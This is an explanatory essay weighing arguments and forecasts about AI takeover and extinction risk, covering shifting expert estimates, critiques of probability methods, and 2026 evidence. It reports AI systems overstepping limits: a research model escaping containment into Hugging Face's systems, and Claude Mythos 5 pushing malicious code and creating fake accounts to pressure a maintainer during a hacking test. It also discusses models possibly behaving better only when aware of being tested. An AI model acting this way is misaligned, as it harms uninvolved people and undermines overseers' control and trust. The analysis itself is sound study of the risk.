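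Both men almost certainly moved closer to the truth on timing, because AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. It is unknown whether they are also more accurate about the danger. Hinton's figures vary a lot. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that the existential risk was "more than 50%". Only the first figure has a time limit, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

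### Christiano on the next year

Christiano was never a sceptic. Matuschak's notes also quote him as calling superintelligent AI the most likely cause of his death. But he was more hopeful than many people in his field. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano had long believed AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

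Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September 2026 and explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He says there is now a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He puts the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three, but warns that these figures don't come from a precise or stable model.

One of Christiano's reasons is how fast AI might improve. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Automated researchers could then improve the systems they run on, and he thinks six months of this might produce more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. His other reason is that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can. It had "long seemed theoretically possible" that such agents would undermine human control and cover their tracks,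 and he says recent incidents suggest that the possibility is more than theoretical.

He doesn't name the incidents. Days earlier, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI and two independent groups had published reports on a research model that escaped containment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If he had this escape in mind, his evidence was different in kind from what moved Hinton and Bengio. ChatGPT was evidence for Carlsmith's first premise, about capability. An escape bears on his later premises, about power-seeking, although it doesn't show that AI systems would try to take over.

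Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by 17 November the board member's estimate for the next year had risen to about 10%, from 4% in September. If the risk in his September figures is spread evenly within each period, starting the year two months later would raise the estimate only to about 4.3%, so the rest of the rise must be a change of mind. By conservation of expected evidence, he should have thought in September that there was at most a 40% chance of his estimate going from 4% to 10%, so the rise needn't mean that he had made a mistake.

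*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from the same week, helps explain the higher number. Christiano thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If the 10% rests on the same assumption, it implies that he gives such a system about a 30% chance of taking over.

He had spent much of his career on the argument, so it would be odd to accuse him of not taking it seriously. He waited for evidence about how fast AI would advance and how trained agents would behave, and changed his estimate when he thought he had some. That looks like caution, but it also means the warning came when, by his own account, there might be only months left to act on it.

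### People who stayed put or worried less

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had seen the same chatbots. In May 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he still expected AI to bring "a new renaissance for humanity". AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports his argument that being smarter won't by itself lead machines to dominate people, since the people who dominate others are "definitely not the smartest".

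This answers anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, but not Carlsmith, who argues that power helps with almost any goal. The comparison is also between people, whose abilities don't differ that much. Humans do dominate chimpanzees, and greater intelligence is a big part of the reason. But LeCun's objection explains why ChatGPT didn't have to change his mind. He was rejecting a premise about what capable AI would want, and a better chatbot gives little evidence about that.

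David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the US president on AI, accuses companies like Anthropic of making gloomy claims to hype their models and shape regulation in their favour, according to the reporter Amrith Ramkumar in a September 2026 broadcast on TPT, an American public television station. This is a reason to discount what companies say about themselves. It applies less to people who have left them, as Ramkumar pointed out about one former Anthropic employee, and hardly at all to Bengio, an academic who was questioning the value of his own work.

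Some informed people have become less worried, including three of the concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. The event that alarmed Bengio somewhat reassured them, because GPT-4 had made policymakers and the public pay attention. They presumably already expected systems like GPT-4, but not society's response. Like Bengio, they changed their minds because of something they observed, and they could hardly have observed it earlier.

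### Counting converts

The public knows about those three only because researchers asked everyone in the group. People who become more worried are easier to hear about, because they tend to write more and newspapers report what they write. Suppose 50 researchers become much more worried and 50 become much less worried. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second write about it, readers will hear of 25 people who became more worried and five who became less worried, although overall opinion hasn't changed.

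The converts also aren't independent of one another. Hinton and Bengio were responding to the same few AI systems, and Bengio credits a talk by Hinton for the point about digital copies. In November 2026 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who was already worried, wrote that recent events were making him expect transformative AI within months rather than years. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), he says that Christiano's interview added to this, because Christiano's standing in the field gives his words "considerable weight". It is sensible to defer to someone who knows the subject well, but a reader who treats Christiano and Häggström as independent witnesses will count some of Christiano's evidence twice.

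## How much weight arguments for AI risk deserve

A reader who sets the converts aside still has to assess the argument itself. Sceptics have several reasons to discount it even if they can't find a mistake in any step. It has many steps, earlier predictions of doom were wrong, nobody has a tested way to estimate the risk, and the people who make the argument may gain from it. Such reasons appeal to people who, like Scott Alexander, don't trust themselves to find the flaw. But the same reasons would apply to almost any long argument for an alarming conclusion, including a correct one.

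### Multiplying the steps

If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 33%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is 3%. Someone who finds every step of an argument plausible should therefore usually find its conclusion much less plausible, but people tend to forget this when each event in a story leads naturally to the next.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have come true, as Carlsmith's do, and such probabilities are hard to estimate by feel. Suppose a woman thinks AI is equally likely to be hard to control, in which case each of five steps has a probability of 95%, or fairly easy to control, in which case each has a probability of 65%. If she multiplies the average for each step, 80%, she gets 33%. The right answer is the average of 77% (0.95 to the fifth power) and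 12% (0.65 to the fifth power), which is about 44%. She overlooked that if the early steps come true, she is probably in the more dangerous world, so by the fifth step she should be using about 90%. Bengio recommends a similar correction in his FAQ. Since nobody knows the probabilities, he would average the product over a range of values, perhaps taken from a poll of experts.

There may also be more than one route to the same disaster. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio notes that an AI might develop a drive to preserve itself as a side effect of an innocent goal, or a person who would welcome AI overlords might give it that drive. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 55%. Bengio's two routes both require an AI able to overpower people, so they aren't independent.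 If they share one step with an 80% chance, the total is 52%, and it falls further with each additional step they share.

Additional arguments for the same claim about AI risk may not justify more worry, although additional routes to disaster do. In the blog post *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the researcher Richard Ngo writes that weak arguments are easy to invent and that one strong argument outweighs many weak ones. He takes the large number of arguments for AI safety as weak evidence against their quality.

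The concerned forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also applied the multiplication to survival. If humanity needs five things to go right to survive, each 80% likely, survival is 33% likely and catastrophe 67%. If catastrophe instead requires five steps at 80% each, it is 33% likely. The estimate therefore depends on which outcome a person breaks into steps, even when the steps are equally plausible. Multiplying helps readers find out which premise they doubt, but it is a poor way to settle on a final number. It also doesn't support estimates as low as many sceptics want. To reach 0.1% in five steps, a sceptic has to give each step about 25%, which is lower than what people usually mean by "plausible".

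A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's account of the collaboration raised another objection, that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. He thought this one was very probably no exception, since it had failed to persuade a group of people chosen for their predictive record. He had learned to expect this from academic philosophy, which is full of arguments with plausible premises that convince few people besides their authors. The objection is serious, but superforecasters' resistance has become weaker evidence since he wrote, because they went on to underestimate AI progress by more than the experts did. Another commenter asked whether the concerned group also trusts many-step arguments on other subjects. If they trust only this one, that looks like special pleading.

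### Failed prophecies and extinct mammals

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Religious groups have announced many dates for the end of the world. Treating the case for AI risk as another such prediction means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. A car insurer does the same when it estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city.

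The fact that no prediction of human extinction has come true doesn't show that all of them were unfounded, because nobody would be alive to record one that had. Warnings of disasters that leave survivors are a fairer comparison, and their record is mixed. Epidemiologists warned for years that a pandemic was coming, and one came in 2020.

The conclusion depends on the reference class. The concerned forecasters started from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and Bengio mentions the Europeans who invaded the Americas with far better technology than the people who lived there. A sceptic can point out that nobody has ever built an AI that surpasses people at everything, a technology that could kill everyone, or supply chains that run without human workers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's account suggested that this lack of precedent explains why the two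 sides argue so differently. Sceptics can say that these things have never happened, while worried people need several steps to explain why the future will be different. The explanation is plausible, but as another commenter replied, having the harder position to defend doesn't make anyone's argument more reliable.

Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument about which similarities matter. Someone who says that people will learn to manage AI as they learned to manage electricity assumes that AI systems' ability to plan and copy themselves makes little difference. That premise may be true, but it could be wrong, just as any of Carlsmith's premises could be.

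### Estimates without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all these comparisons. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by past cases, a trustworthy model or personal judgement, and that none of these works for AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests also help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. AI forecasters have no comparable evidence, so they rely on judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

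People trust forecasters with good records, but Narayanan and Kapoor think no record could show skill at forecasting very unlikely events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which is better, or a trillion under another common scoring rule.

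That is too pessimistic, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with less than a 1% chance, about a thousand questions would be enough for the first scoring rule. Researchers could ask about a thousand unlikely disasters smaller than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object, reasonably, that someone good at forecasting those might be bad at forecasting AI takeovers.

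Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. One popular scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will pick a number from the high end of her range. The first two reasons seem justified. The third is weaker, because someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should estimate it at about 5%, which is the average, even though it looks very high to anyone thinking in powers of ten.

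The economist and journalist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that even an accurate estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would help much. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power. They could have been exactly right and still been ruined, because they hadn't considered whether the power would go into mainframes or into laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two people who both put the risk from AI at 5% may want different precautions, because one fears a system that escapes its makers and the other fears a dictator whose systems obey him perfectly.

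These are good reasons not to take any particular number very seriously. But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to regulate AI, and if it does nothing, it acts much as it would if it thought the risk was small. Bengio agrees that nobody has a quantitative model. He would trust expert polls to some extent, roughly as people trust economists' long-range predictions, but he doesn't think the polls are enough to settle policy.

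Narayanan and Kapoor have trouble keeping to their own standard. They write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast about existential risk. They also want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay commented that the uncertain risk could also be high, and asked whether the policies shouldn't do some good in that case too.

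Part of this dispute is about the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict what people may do, so they don't discuss why estimates might be too low. Bengio puts it on those who want to carry on, because the stakes are so high that he would need very strong evidence before he stopped worrying. Both are defensible views about who should have to justify a policy, but neither bears on how likely the catastrophe is. The other side's failure to meet its burden is therefore no reason for a sceptic to lower her credence or for a worried person to raise his.

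Narayanan and Kapoor also compare the case for urgent action to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable. Bengio answers that the probability isn't tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave 5% to an outcome as bad as extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust surveys like this because of who chooses to answer them. But even a tenth of that figure would be 0.5%, and many people insure their homes against fires less likely than that in any given year.

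Two years later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on how fast those abilities improve. They want society to rely on many defences, above all on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also take seriously the idea that AI might speed up its own progress by automating AI research, and they have begun to test it. So far, expert reviewers have rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. This is better scepticism than refusing to put a number on the risk, because they have said which observation would count against them and plan to keep repeating the test.

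### Who gains from the argument

Harford mentions attention as a common motive for making predictions. He also tells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France meant to execute. When the king asked the astrologer to predict his own death, he said he would die three days before the king, which saved his life. Researchers who warn about AI have less at stake, but the commenter who distrusted long arguments pointed out that they are among the most important people in history if they are right. A superforecaster loses very little by admitting that the risk is 2% rather than 0.1%.

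AI companies are a more complicated case. According to Harford, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%. A cynic could call that advertising, but Anthropic has also played dangers down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the complaint that the company wrote to Congress that some hacking incidents were caused by a misconfigured test and did not show misaligned goals, a claim it later withdrew. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Bengio notes that many of those who want AI to go faster are very rich people and lobbyists with a financial stake in it.

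It is easy to find a selfish motive for either side of the debate over AI risk. A motive is a good reason to check a claim, especially one that only an AI company can check, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Whether a sceptic may disregard the argument

Even together, these discounts don't reduce the probability to zero. This is a problem for anyone who dismisses the arguments using Fantl's principle that people may disregard an argument when they know its conclusion is false. In the FRI's latest panel, the median expert gave a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Someone who said "I know this won't happen, and there's a 2% chance that it will" would sound confused.

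The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, at 0.12%, are a harder case. Like the friend of Ye's champion swimmer, they might know something despite a small chance of being wrong. But they have no record to rely on comparable to the many times strong swimmers have come back safely. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that many of them found their own estimates worryingly high, and people don't usually worry about things they know won't happen. Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million, could claim Fantl's licence with more confidence.

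By Alexander's reasoning, a person who can't tell good arguments about AI from bad ones can leave her credence where it was before she heard them. But that doesn't tell her what her credence should have been in the first place. On the Bronze Age, Alexander could adopt the opinion of archaeologists, who mostly agreed. If she adopts the opinion of people who have studied AI risk, her credence will fall somewhere between about 0.1% and 20%, and even 0.1% is too high to ignore.

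### The evidence of 2026

In 2023, the sceptics said that real demonstrations of harmful behaviour would move them more than theory, and three years later they had one to consider. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a July 2026 test of how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge. The testers deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and turned off some of their safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

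People who worry about AI see this as support for Carlsmith's later premises, about systems that bypass people in ways nobody intended. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons as if the situation is a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepted that this incident and some earlier ones involved failures of alignment as well as of security.

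A sceptic can reply that the testers told a system to hack, removed its safeguards and connected it to the internet, and that it was pursuing the task they set, not power for itself. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who sues AI companies, takes a position in between. He has long thought that a catastrophe would more likely come from AI that fails to do what people intend than from the malignant machines of science fiction. He thinks events are starting to support this view, and that stories about rogue machines distract people from realistic policies.

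How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on how surprising it would have been if AI were never going to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a woman thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing something like it by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises her probability of catastrophe from 2% to about 4%. Someone who thought such incidents were nearly certain either way should hardly change their estimate.

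Newer models behaved better in researchers' tests, but this too has more than one explanation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree over whether the improvement comes from better training or a greater awareness of being tested. If it comes from awareness, it is much weaker evidence that the newer models are safer, though it should still carry some weight.

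The most reassuring assessments of AI risk in 2026 came with large reservations. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low. The company's previous report had called that risk "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The August report's argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities and that the company would probably prevent the worst harm from misbehaviour it already knows about. Anyone who distrusts arguments for AI risk because they are long has the same reason to distrust this argument that the risk is low.

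Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that case for METR. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and found its report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

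A sceptic can fairly cite this review as independent support for the view that today's systems are safe enough, but a worried reader can reply that the main reason for comfort will disappear as the models improve. That may already be happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again found the risk from July's models low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

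Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. It adds that much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations. Even full publication, then, might not have settled the argument.

### Advice for people who aren't experts

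Someone who isn't an expert can listen to a whole argument for AI risk without deciding in advance that it has to change her mind. If she finds no flaw, she can say so and add that she might have missed one. She should give more weight to how people who can check a particular step respond to it, especially if they don't all get their opinions from one another. She may be able to check some steps herself. An economist, for example, can judge well whether companies will have strong incentives to deploy risky systems, even if she knows nothing about how the systems work.

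It also helps to notice which question a speaker is answering. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public claims about AI by valence (roughly, whether AI is good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (where it is heading). Someone who says that chatbots make silly mistakes may not disagree with someone who says that AI could be dangerous in ten years. Bengio complains that people often argue as though AI will stay at its current level for ever.

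Before the next piece of news arrives, she can write down what would change her mind and by how much. Suppose her credence in a catastrophe is 2%, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will resist being shut down outside a test. If seeing that would raise her credence to 6%, not seeing it must lower it to 1%, because 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% is 2%. She should also be precise about what counts, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the answer that leaves her opinion unchanged. The July incident would have been a much better test of people's views if they had said beforehand whether it mattered that the safety filters were off, or that the model had concluded its victims weren't real.

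Finally, she should judge how likely extinction from AI is separately from which precautions to support. In a world of eight billion people, a measure that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save 160 million lives on average if the risk is 20%, and 800,000 if it is 0.1%. People with either estimate could support the measure if it were cheap, or oppose it if they thought it would slow down the careful companies and leave the careless ones in front. Both figures assume that the measure works, so their size is no reason to approve it without evidence that it does, even if it has "AI safety" in its name.

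A low estimate of the risk from AI may depend on precautions that people are expected to take, so it doesn't show that those precautions are unnecessary. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made this point using the example of asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect it. Similarly, someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% because she expects governments to regulate it can't use that figure as an argument against regulation.
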